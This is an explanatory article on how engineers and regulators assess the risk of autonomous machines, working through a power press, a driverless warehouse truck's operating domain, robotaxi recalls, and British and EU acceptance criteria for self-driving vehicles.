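# Risk assessment for autonomous machines and software, and what regulators need from it

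## How engineers assess risk, and what autonomy changes

Risk assessment is the procedure engineers use to decide whether a machine is safe enough to use and, if it isn't, what to change. Harm is the injury, death or other loss the assessment aims to prevent. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the machine that can lead to harm, such as a spinning, exposed blade. Risk is how likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be. The machine's developer usually does the assessment, an assessor may check it, and a regulator, the responsible public authority, decides what happens to the machine.

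Engineers developed their method of risk assessment around equipment that repeats the same action every cycle. An autonomous system, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, and software agents, which are programs that carry out a task through many steps they choose themselves. Much of the difficulty in assessing these systems comes from habits that made sense for fixed factory machines, so this section first explains how the method works on those machines.

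### The cycle, worked on a press

The reference text for machinery is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), better known as ISO 12100. It sets out five steps for designers to follow in order: set the limits of the machine, identify its hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The designer then repeats the process. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) legally requires manufacturers to take the same five steps. It replaces the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027 and does not cover road vehicles.

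In a press, for example, a ram drives a tool down onto sheet metal, and an operator puts each blank in and takes each part out by hand. The designer sets the machine's limits, starting with the intended use (one trained operator, indoors, sheet up to a stated thickness) and adding predictable misuse, such as reaching in to straighten a crooked blank or taping down a guard switch to save time. The limits also cover who else comes near, including visitors who know nothing about presses, and how long the press's components last.

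Besides the obvious hazard of crushing someone between the tool and the bed, a press can start unexpectedly. ISO's list of causes includes a control failure, a knocked switch, power returning after a cut, and gravity acting on a raised part.

The designer then estimates the risk. The severity is high because losing a hand is permanent. The likelihood depends on how often the operator's hand is under the ram and whether the operator could pull it out in time. If the operator makes ten parts a minute, that hand goes under the ram 4,800 times in an eight-hour shift. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a badly timed stroke on each reach would then injure someone about once in 200 shifts, roughly a working year. Designers seldom have such a probability, and ISO accepts that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible. It also warns against treating a short or empty accident record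 as proof of low risk.

The designer then compares the estimate with an acceptance criterion, a limit set in advance on how much risk is tolerable. Under ISO's criterion, risk reduction must at least meet legal requirements, given the current state of the art, so a press without safeguards fails.

Designers also follow an order when reducing risk. The best measure is to remove the hazard by design, for example by using a sliding tray to carry the blank in so that no hand goes under the ram. Where hands still need access, the designer adds safeguards. An interlocking guard is a door connected to the controls so that the press cannot stroke while the door is open, stops if someone opens it, and does not start merely because someone shuts it. A two-hand control keeps the operator's hands on the buttons but does not protect a colleague standing alongside. Designers turn to warnings and instructions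 last.

Engineers then repeat the cycle because a power-driven door can trap fingers, which is a new hazard. The risk that remains after all the protective measures is the residual risk, such as the risk to a fitter who has to work inside with the guard off. On the second pass, engineers also find that protecting the operator's hand now depends on a switch and a controller. If they fail, the press is as dangerous as before, and perhaps more so, since the operator has learned to trust the door.

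### Faults with a rate and faults without one

Engineers normally distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones when judging how far to trust a safety device such as a switch. Ron Bell, a control-systems specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explained the distinction in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia in 1998, when IEC 61508, now the general standard for electronic safety systems, was still a draft. Random hardware failures come from wear and decay. Nobody can say when a particular switch will fail, but testing a thousand of them gives a failure rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or maintenance, and include all those caused by software faults. A systematic failure happens every time the same circumstances arise.

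Engineers can easily use a known failure rate to estimate how much of the time a safety device will be out of action. If a guard switch sticks in the "closed" position once in a million hours on average, and the fault goes undetected until a technician's yearly test (every 8,760 hours), the failure falls on average midway between tests. The switch is therefore out of action for about λT/2 of the time, where λ is the failure rate and T is the test interval. In this example, that fraction is 0.0044.

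IEC 61508 uses this number, the probability that a protection system fails when called on, to sort such systems into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers failure probabilities from one in ten down to one in a hundred. Each further level is ten times stricter, and level 4 runs from one in 10,000 down to one in 100,000. The single switch is in level 2. With a second, independent switch, the chance that both have failed drops to about (λT)²/3, or 0.000026, which on arithmetic alone reaches level 4.

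Suppose both switches feed controllers that run the same program, and the program mishandles a door that someone opens and slams very fast. Both channels then fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities does not give the probability that both fail. Bell treats such faults as the limiting factor on what a safety system can achieve.

He also reports that no method of putting a number on them had been widely accepted, which is why software standards prescribe how people must work. The draft graded techniques such as coding standards, modular design and formal methods (mathematical reasoning about the program) by how strongly it recommended each one at each integrity level. The chip industry also treats systematic failures separately. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that engineers deal with them through rigorous development and leave them out of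 the failure-rate calculation. Aviation makes a similar distinction. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, a failure condition that would typically destroy an airliner should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A mistake in requirements or design does not count as a failure, and the applicant addresses such mistakes through "development assurance", planned work to find and correct them.

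A safety integrity level for software describes how carefully people built it. An official who reads it as a measured failure rate will be wrong by an unknown amount. The assumption that careful people make fewer mistakes is reasonable but hard to check. Bell cites an analysis of 34 control-system incidents in which 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system went into use. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that the component failures measured in bench tests were never the main concern.

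### Five assumptions that autonomy breaks

The guarded press met five conditions so easily that nobody had to write them down. It could cause harm only if something failed or someone defeated the guard. The designer could list what was around the machine. Everyone knew what a correct stroke looked like. The press did not change after it was assessed, and a person was in charge of it.

In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The software could not recognise the construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said every recalled car had the problem, which would be expected of a design limit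 but not of wear. Engineers call such a limit a functional insufficiency because it causes a hazard even though every part works as specified. A risk assessment that begins with broken parts will miss it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that safety work has to ask what harm follows when a system does what its makers intended.

London's Docklands Light Railway shows that autonomous machines are easier to make safe when engineers can list what they will meet. Its trains drive themselves and have a good safety record, but McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Public roads are not controlled in this way. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, contrasts aircraft propellers with automated lane keeping, where a car steers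 itself along its lane. Propeller engineers work from a set list of hazardous effects and show that no component failure leads to any of them, but no such simple list exists for lane keeping. Developers therefore declare an operating domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed and users in which the system is meant to work. This shortens the list of what the car may meet, but the list is still incomplete.

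Correct behaviour is hard to specify. A human driver told to go from York to London fills in the details on the way, as McDermid and colleagues note, but for an autonomous car somebody has to supply them beforehand. One of their examples is giving way to emergency services, and they cite a Cruise driverless car's crash in San Francisco in August 2023 as a sign that this does not always happen. A rule to give way is easy to write, but it is harder to specify how early the car should pull over, or what it should do at a green light when there is a siren somewhere behind the buildings. Learned components add to the difficulty because their behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. The engineer writes a requirement about pedestrians, but the component works on patterns of pixels.

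The product also changes after the assessment. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses with lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened a further query into 2,895 vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, from the agency's own filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. But the total is not public, and most of NHTSA's first investigation took place after the update, so outsiders can't tell from this whether the cars got better or worse. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and a query is not a finding. Still, the update made the car a different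 product, so evidence about the earlier version could not show whether the new one was safe.

European machinery law is still largely written for machines with a person in charge. The operator must be able to see from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts. One of the case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) is a drone that inspects an underground mine, where it has no satellite positioning and can lose its radio link. No operator can step in when the link drops, so the engineers concentrated on making the drone retrace its path and land by itself. Keeping a person partly in charge is not an easy solution either. McDermid and colleagues think shared control of a car may carry more risk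 than full automation, because people supervise machines poorly and handovers go wrong.

### Supplement the old methods or replace them?

McDermid and colleagues, at the University of York, hold that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes". They say engineers should keep looking for single points of failure and using conventional methods for conventional parts, but should also add new steps. Teams look for hazards scenario by scenario, because a full list is unrealistic. They plan for the system straying outside its operating domain when handing control to a human is impracticable. They also examine training data and learned components in their own right. Teams have tried the machine-learning part of this process on satellite wildfire detection, emergency braking for pedestrians and software that advises doctors about sepsis. The process for whole systems has had less use.

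Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They say it is widely accepted that machine learning is "disruptive for safety engineering methods and practices". Their strongest argument is about fault models, which describe how a thing goes wrong so that engineers know what to control and test. Engineers base these models on physical laws for hardware and logical laws for ordinary software. They have no adequate theory of how learned components operate, so nobody can say with confidence which development practices would make one safe. The report therefore advises using such components, for now, only in functions whose failure people can accept, and learning from those uses. The industry has not waited for this experience before running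 robotaxis with passengers on public streets.

The camps are less separate than this suggests, and nobody in the dispute proposes abandoning the cycle of setting limits, identifying hazards, estimating risk and reducing it. Two of the York authors contributed to the Dagstuhl seminar, and its report also records the milder opinion that safety is a property of the whole system, so a learned component shouldn't radically change how engineers handle the rest. Khlaaf would drop the hardware techniques and build on system-level ones, such as those in the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. Farrell and colleagues want a "step change" in how engineers understand and apply verification.

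The York and Dagstuhl groups differ over the evidence that goes into the risk assessment cycle. McDermid and colleagues at York concede that their approach is not precise about how much evidence is enough, and that the established models of faults and failures need reconsidering. Those concessions cover most of what the Dagstuhl group says is missing. York seems right that the cycle still applies. But for conventional software, engineers relied on rigorous development in place of a failure rate, drawing on decades of experience of what rigour meant. They don't yet have comparable knowledge of what rigour means in training. One workaround is to surround the learned component with conventional software that can overrule it. The Dagstuhl participants thought this promising, but also thought it would lose much of what makes training useful.

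### What the regulator decides

An official with an assessment in hand can permit the system, restrict it, require changes or withdraw it, and each decision draws on different information. Permission depends on the residual risk under stated conditions of use. Smith doubts that a single judgement at one moment can settle that for complex systems, and mentions "probation in the field" as an alternative. To restrict a system, the official needs finer detail about which conditions carry the risk. After the construction-zone recall, Waymo said it was operating as normal on surface streets. The boundary between the two is easy to draw when the known hazard is on freeways.

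To require a change, the regulator needs to know what caused the problem and to have an agreed way of showing that the change worked. In the school-bus query, NHTSA is going back to ask what caused the later incidents and whether the first fix was adequate.

Regulators usually withdraw a product only as a last resort. Under the European machinery regulation, the authority first orders the company to correct a product that breaks the rules. If the company does nothing or the risk persists, the authority must ensure that the product is withdrawn from sale, recalled from users, or banned or restricted on the market. If a product meets every safety requirement but still puts people at risk, a separate article requires the authority to make the company remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it.

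## Describing the system, where it will work and whom it could harm

Setting the limits of the press was quick because the press stayed in one place and did one thing. The same step takes far more work for an autonomous system. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that is physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home but poses different hazards in each. Before anyone can assess the robot, someone has to define the scope of the assessment by writing down where the robot works, what it does there and who is nearby.

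### A truck in a warehouse

In an invented example, a company wants to run a driverless pallet truck in a warehouse hall. The truck weighs 1,500 kg and lifts up to 1,000 kg. It carries pallets between the loading dock and the racks, while staff called pickers collect single items on foot from the same aisles.

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, ask developers to describe three things together: what the system can do by itself, the surroundings it must handle, and the scenarios it will encounter during its tasks. If any one changes, developers need to recheck the other two.

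The truck chooses its route and speed, when to brake, and whether to steer around an obstacle. The warehouse's ordering software assigns its jobs, and a person stacks each pallet. The stacking belongs in the scope of the assessment because a badly stacked load can fall on someone even when the truck brakes correctly. The University of York's *SACE*, a guide to building the safety case for an autonomous system, has a similar example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load its parcels safely. In one scenario for the truck, it and a picker approach the same blind corner from different aisles.

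Developers of road vehicles often summarise all this as a level of automation, usually on the SAE J3016 scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The main change comes at level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road at least some of the time. Below level 3, the system only helps and the driver stays responsible for control, according to a regulation on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

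The levels therefore describe who does the driving, not how likely or severe a harm is. On the road, the warehouse truck would be level 4 because it needs no driver inside its domain. A 40-tonne driverless lorry on a motorway would also be level 4, but at 25 metres per second it has over 4,000 times the kinetic energy of the loaded truck at 1.5 metres per second. Doubling the truck's top speed would also make it more dangerous without changing its level. Osborne and Hawkins find the levels too coarse even for describing what a vehicle can do, so an inspector would learn very little from a permit for "level 4 vehicles".

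### Writing the operating domain

Engineers disagree about what an operating domain is. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, ranging from everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road to the conditions in which it can operate safely. The first definition would include puddles in a warehouse truck's domain because warehouses have puddles. The second would include them only if the truck can operate safely in them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the conditions a system is "specifically designed to function" in, which falls somewhere between the two. An official who takes "inside the domain" to mean "shown to be safe" may be approving conditions that the developer designed for but has not shown to be safe.

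International guidance on this is unfinished. The UN's vehicle-rules forum may adopt a guidance document for automated driving in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Whichever definition the developer uses, each condition needs a limit and a way to check it while the system is running. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, gives an example of the precision this takes: experts limited an image-recognition system to parts rotated by no more than 30 degrees either way and shifted by no more than 5 millimetres. For the truck, the developer might declare these eight conditions (the numbers are invented):

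| Condition | Limit | How the truck detects leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped aisles at least 3 m wide | Laser scanner compares the surroundings with the map; more than 10 cm of uncertainty counts as outside |
| Floor | Dry, slope no more than 2% | Tilt sensor for slope, wheel slip for water |
| Light | 100 to 2,000 lux | Light sensor beside each camera |
| Air | Scanner range of at least 15 m despite dust or steam | Scanner looks for reflectors at known distances |
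| Load | No more than 1,000 kg, nothing overhanging the pallet | Weight sensor in the forks, scanners at the sides |
| Speed | No more than 1.5 m/s | Two independent wheel sensors |
| People | No more than 12 on foot, all adults who have had a safety briefing | Badge gate at the staff door counts them in and out |
| Network | Reply from the warehouse server within 0.5 s | Timer on the truck |

A system has to respond safely when it leaves its operating domain, as well as detect that it has left. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) consider driverless lorries that run between depots and are not meant for heavy snow. The developer has to show that the lorry measures snowfall correctly, recognises when the snow has passed the limit, and then stops safely. The template argument they start from lacks the third claim, so they add it. They regard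 exits from the domain as inevitable, so they suggest tracking how often the lorry fails to detect heavy snow once it is in service. If it misses it too often, the developer can change the sensors or narrow the domain.

Osborne and Hawkins propose a reduced domain as an alternative to stopping when conditions get worse but remain manageable. In dim light, for example, the truck could carry on at 0.5 m/s.

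The floor condition is the weakest of the eight. Suppose the truck takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor. From 1.5 m/s, it travels 0.75 m before the brakes act and another 1.1 m while braking, for a total of about 1.9 m. If water halves the braking, the total is 3 m. With a safety distance of 2.5 m, which looks generous on a dry floor, the truck would hit a person on a wet floor at 0.7 m/s, nearly half its full speed. The wheel-slip check would not prevent this, because the wheels slip only once the truck is in the puddle. "Dry" is also the kind of "fuzzy" boundary that *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) warns against.

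At 1.2 m/s the truck would stop in about 2 m even on a wet floor, and the developer could delete the dry-floor condition. The owner in this example wants the faster truck, so staff must keep the floor dry by mopping up spills, and must close the aisle on the truck's map until they have. An official can ask what supports each entry in the right-hand column of such a table. If a check depends on people, the official can inspect the procedure they follow. A condition with no working check does not limit the truck.

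*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits of a system's domain do not always match the limits of the data used to train its learned components. For example, low sun through the dock door could stay under 2,000 lux and still produce glare and long shadows unlike anything in the training images. A second learned component could flag unfamiliar images, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves such detectors out because they would need their own training, assurance and operating domain.

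### How much detail is enough

Too little detail in the scope hides hazards. In two examples from the University of York guidance, a scope that lists "walls" misses glass ones, which some laser sensors cannot detect, and one that lists "people" misses the differences between children and adults. The guidance also warns that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

Osborne and Hawkins would start with a coarse list and add detail only where the safety analysis shows that it matters. "Moisture" is enough at first, because nobody yet knows whether the problem will be water under the wheels or a film on the camera lens. This is practical and keeps developers from building sensors to recognise things that make no difference. But the analysis works from the list, so it may never consider an item that nobody thought of at the start. Osborne and Hawkins offer the method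 for review and have not shown that it catches such omissions. The York guidance suggests comparing the listed scenarios with data from systems already in use, as an outside check.

### Users, bystanders and people elsewhere

The pickers are in the truck's scope because they work beside it every day. Delivery drivers also walk in through the open dock door, which has no badge gate, so the count in the table is wrong whenever a lorry is unloading. Agency cleaners come at night. Under the York guidance, developers should look for "non-mission interactions", meaning encounters with people who have no part in the system's task. An official can do a rough version of this by using the site's shift rota, visitor book and floor plan to check that the scope includes everyone who could be in the hall.

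The truck could harm people without coming into contact with them. If it loses its network connection, it could stop as designed but block a fire exit. The scope should therefore specify where the truck may stop as well as where it may drive.

European rules on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with no driver, show one useful way to be specific about people. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer must declare the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to, the car's safety distance and its maximum speed, which can't exceed 30 km/h. Testers then place an object of that size in awkward spots, such as behind a curve or just over the top of a ramp. For the truck, the smallest person to detect might be a picker lying on the floor after a fall, perhaps 25 cm high. A laser scanner sweeping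 the hall at a height of 30 cm would miss that person.

The description also includes misuse, as it did for the press. Pickers might ride on the forks, hang a jacket over a scanner, or step in front of the truck because they know it will stop. The 2022 EU regulation counts foreseeable misuse by passengers and other road users among the hazards that arise without any fault in the system.

Under the same regulation, manufacturers must list the maps, remote systems and off-board equipment a vehicle uses. A remote operator may help a vehicle, for instance by changing its route, but may not drive it. If the truck has a remote operator who can clear it to pass an abandoned trolley, the scope should state what the operator can see, how many trucks they look after, and what happens when the connection drops. Under the valet-parking rules, the manufacturer must also ensure that outside information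 is available and secure, and describe in the operating manual who does what and how planned changes to the domain are assessed. In the warehouse, for example, moving a rack can make the truck's map wrong. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, argue that technical measures alone can't reduce risk to a tolerable level in systems like these, and that operating procedures, management and regulation have to contribute.

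### Which harms count

Engineers usually take their definition of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the reference for writers of safety standards. It covers injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment, but much of the work on automated driving concentrates on physical injury. Koopman and Widen (2024) propose defining risk by a broader "loss" that includes negative effects on society and the death of animals. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), Nolte, Brettin and colleagues agree that the usual scope is too narrow but think this proposal mostly shifts the difficulty to defining "loss". They would count as harm any violation of what the people affected value, such as mobility or respect for the law.

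McDermid and colleagues address these matters in a separate assessment of whether a system is socially acceptable, covering benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness. The results then influence what counts as acceptable in the safety assessment.

Safety and ethics are easier to assess separately. Probability and severity can describe an event such as a broken ankle, but they don't fit questions of fairness or rights. Unfairness is a pattern across many events. For example, the night cleaners might face most of the truck's risk while the day staff get most of its convenience. (The acceptance criterion should settle how far such a split is tolerable.) Cameras that record the staff all day raise a question of rights even if the truck never touches anyone. Both issues should still appear in the scope, with the name of whoever is assessing them, because otherwise the safety team and the ethics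 team can each assume that the other is doing it.

### One word, two meanings

Nolte and colleagues also argue that people can agree that vehicles must be "safe" but mean different things by the word. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is low enough to tolerate, while in everyday speech and some legal writing the word means that the system poses no danger. If the warehouse's engineer tells the staff that the truck is safe, the engineer may mean that it will cause one minor injury in several years, but the staff may think that nobody will get hurt.

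The German regulation on autonomous vehicles treats safety as both the absence of risk and tolerable risk. One clause requires the authority to revoke a permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", which, read literally, would ban every vehicle on the road. Another clause allows operation that doesn't significantly endanger people beyond the general risk of local traffic. The regulation also sets a third standard, that tests must show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The UN and EU rules consistently treat safety as tolerable risk, although they never define risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to an "acceptably safe standard", and Nolte and colleagues consider it the most consistent of the texts they compared.

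The paper examines the wording of the laws but not how authorities or courts apply it, so it shows that the texts conflict without establishing how much trouble this has caused. Either way, a simple remedy is to state in the scope which harms it covers and whether "safe" means no risk or a tolerable one.

### When harm is the purpose

These definitions are hardest to apply to weapons, because a weapon that harms nobody and destroys nothing may have failed. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from automated driving to air-defence missiles stationed among civilians. In the paper, "inherent risk" means risk that engineers can treat but never eliminate, since nobody can foresee everything in an open environment. The paper divides the risks around such a system into three categories.

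- **Unintended harm from the system**, such as debris falling on a house or a missile launching by itself. Engineers should reduce this as they would for a civilian machine.
- **Intended harm**, meaning the destruction of an object that poses a threat. Reducing it would defeat the purpose of the weapon, so they leave it to military decisions and the law of armed conflict.
- **Harm from the attacker**, which the system is there to prevent. This means comparing deployment with non-deployment, and allowing for the possibility that the missiles become a target themselves or escalate the conflict.

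The categories clarify some hard cases. If the system mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, every part might have worked as specified. The proposal still defines this as unintended harm because the airliner posed no threat, so the developer has to reduce the risk of it.

The third category is used to justify accepting the other two, but it is harder to use. Braun and colleagues concede that its risks are extremely hard to calculate because they depend on what an adversary will do. Development can also take decades, so the threat may have changed by the time the system is ready. Whoever estimates the threat can therefore largely determine whether the balance of risks favours deployment. The proposal is also conceptual and includes an illustration but no worked numbers.

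Braun and colleagues say their balance does not shift risk unfairly between groups, because it weighs benefit and collateral damage within the same scenario. But even within one scenario, the people under the falling debris may live some distance from the building the missile protected. A scope that lists only the protected site would leave them out.

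## Setting the level of risk that will be accepted

Once developers have listed the harms that count and who could suffer them, somebody has to decide how much of that risk is tolerable. They should decide before anyone gathers evidence, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a criterion the system already meets.

Suppose a driverless car has 8 injury crashes in 10 million miles. If local drivers as a whole average 10 over that distance, the developer can call the car 20% safer than human drivers. If sober, attentive drivers average 6, the same car has a third more crashes than they do. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer who chooses between them after seeing the result has a strong incentive to choose the first. The developer could also choose which injuries to count, on which roads, and when to stop counting.

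If the criterion for acceptable risk is set early, engineers know what to test and the regulator has grounds for acting later. The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, gave the second reason in 2022 when they recommended that ministers publish a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, describes the debate that followed.

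### Limits, costs and comparisons

The simplest criterion is an absolute limit, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour for each potentially catastrophic failure condition. Regulators derived that figure from accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion each.

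Anyone who applies this limit to cars has to be careful with the units. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death in roughly 7 million hours of driving, close to aviation's allowance for all system failures together. But one airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. The aviation figure also leaves out design mistakes, which are a large part of the risk from a driverless car.

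Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines risk limits with a cost test, under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). As a guideline, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds.

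Suppose each of the 12 pickers in the warehouse has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of being killed by the driverless truck, and a better scanner would halve that risk. Over ten years, the scanner would prevent 0.0012 deaths on average. At £2 million per death, roughly the value British transport planners use, that is worth £2,400. The owner would have to buy a £2,000 scanner and could refuse a £100,000 one. At £8,000, the owner and an inspector could reasonably disagree, because the law sets no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

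Regulators can also compare a new system with the one it replaces. French railway engineers have long used the rule that a new system as a whole must be at least as safe as the existing one. This lets them accept more risk in one part of the system if they remove enough elsewhere to compensate.

Vehicle regulations use the phrase "free from unreasonable risk", which amounts to a comparison with a human driver. Nolte and colleagues quote the definition in the UN's lane-keeping rules and the EU's 2022 regulation, where a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A draft UN regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark, and in June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

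### Which human driver?

The Law Commissions considered three versions of the human benchmark:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average driver

The crash rate a machine must beat can depend heavily on which human driver it is compared with. Suppose drivers have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles, an average of 1 per million miles. If drunk, tired or distracted drivers have 40 of those crashes in 10 million miles, the other drivers have 60 in 90 million, or 0.67 per million. If half of those 60 were somebody else's fault, a driver who never caused a crash would still be in 0.33 per million. A machine with 0.8 crashes per million miles would do better than the average driver, but worse than drivers who aren't drunk, tired or distracted, and worse than a driver who never causes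 a crash.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The joint report records the view that all three standards were too low, and a concern about how fairly the risk would be distributed. The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers. The government of the day proposed the standard "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

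Parliament wrote two aims into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. Vehicles could meet the first aim without meeting the second. If automated vehicles had 20% fewer deaths per mile than the drivers they replaced, but cheap rides increased traffic by 30%, total deaths would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

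British courts already applied the "competent and careful" standard in careless driving cases, where magistrates decide whether someone drove below it on a particular occasion. They don't have to decide how many crashes per million miles a driver who meets the standard would have. Respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and therefore none for competent and careful driving.

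The public doesn't agree on what "careful and competent" means either. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while another wanted machines to beat the top 5%. Most people accepted the benchmark only once it was clear that it was higher than the average driver. The organisers acknowledge that showing participants a chart that presented the benchmark as a "golden standard" may have raised support above what the wording alone would have produced.

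The officials and their own researchers also describe the benchmark differently. The consultation paper says only that a careful and competent driver is better than average, but the workshop report says the criteria should make clear that the term means the very best drivers. In the example above, the first reading would allow a machine to have almost as many crashes as the average driver, while the second might set a standard that most sober motorists would fail.

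### Why the draft has no number

In June 2026 the government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Most of its ten principles describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adjusting to the weather and being predictable. Others cover vulnerable road users, the emergency services and staying within the operating domain. The draft does not deal with handing control back to a person, which the government plans to cover elsewhere.

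Some respondents had asked for a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined for three main reasons. For some years, trials in Britain will be too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets such a target. A fair baseline is hard to find because risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Casualty figures are available only after collisions happen, so a minister would not yet have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

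These are good reasons not to use a casualty target to decide whether vehicles are allowed on the road. They are weaker reasons for having no number at all, because the government could still have set a casualty rate that would trigger a review once enough vehicles were in use. The draft sets no outcomes beyond the two aims in the Act. Ministers must report every year on whether the vehicles are meeting those aims, and they will eventually have to decide what counts as failure, perhaps after seeing the results.

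The department chose observable behaviour instead, partly because people find it easier to describe. Workshop participants talked about leaving space for cyclists or slowing down on a blind bend, and seldom about casualty rates. The department can also build on the driving examiners' framework, which Britain's driving test agency and vehicle approval agency have adapted for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, with a benchmark driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

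The draft contains something close to a statistical definition. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a developer couldn't satisfy it by outperforming the average driver in Phoenix.

The Statement was still a draft in late November 2026. The consultation had closed on 9 September, and MPs debated the rules on 25 November. Lightwood (2026), a transport minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it in 2027. The law firm CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of that year. On 27 November, Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the motor trade's professional institute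 had complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. But ITS UK, another industry body, supports the draft as a foundation for regulation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

### Will careful behaviour mean fewer casualties?

The government's case is based on its prediction that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer overall.

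Machines don't drink, text or fall asleep, so a machine that always drove like an attentive person would avoid many of today's crashes. The department notes that human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. Machines would not necessarily reduce collisions by that much, because they make errors of their own.

The weakest part of the prediction is its assumption that a driving test reveals as much about a machine as about a person. An examiner who sees a person stop properly at two pedestrian crossings can expect them to stop at a third. A learned component might handle the first two and miss the third because of an odd shadow. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles on average. Examiners would have about a 2% chance of seeing it in 200 miles of test driving, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would make it ten times a day.

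The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which summarises 80 responses to the call for evidence, includes the objection that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A driver who misjudges cyclists at roundabouts endangers only the cyclists they meet, whereas a software flaw causes the same misjudgement in every car that runs the software. Simulation and track tests can cover far more situations than a road test, and the government intends to use them, but someone still has to identify the situations to test.

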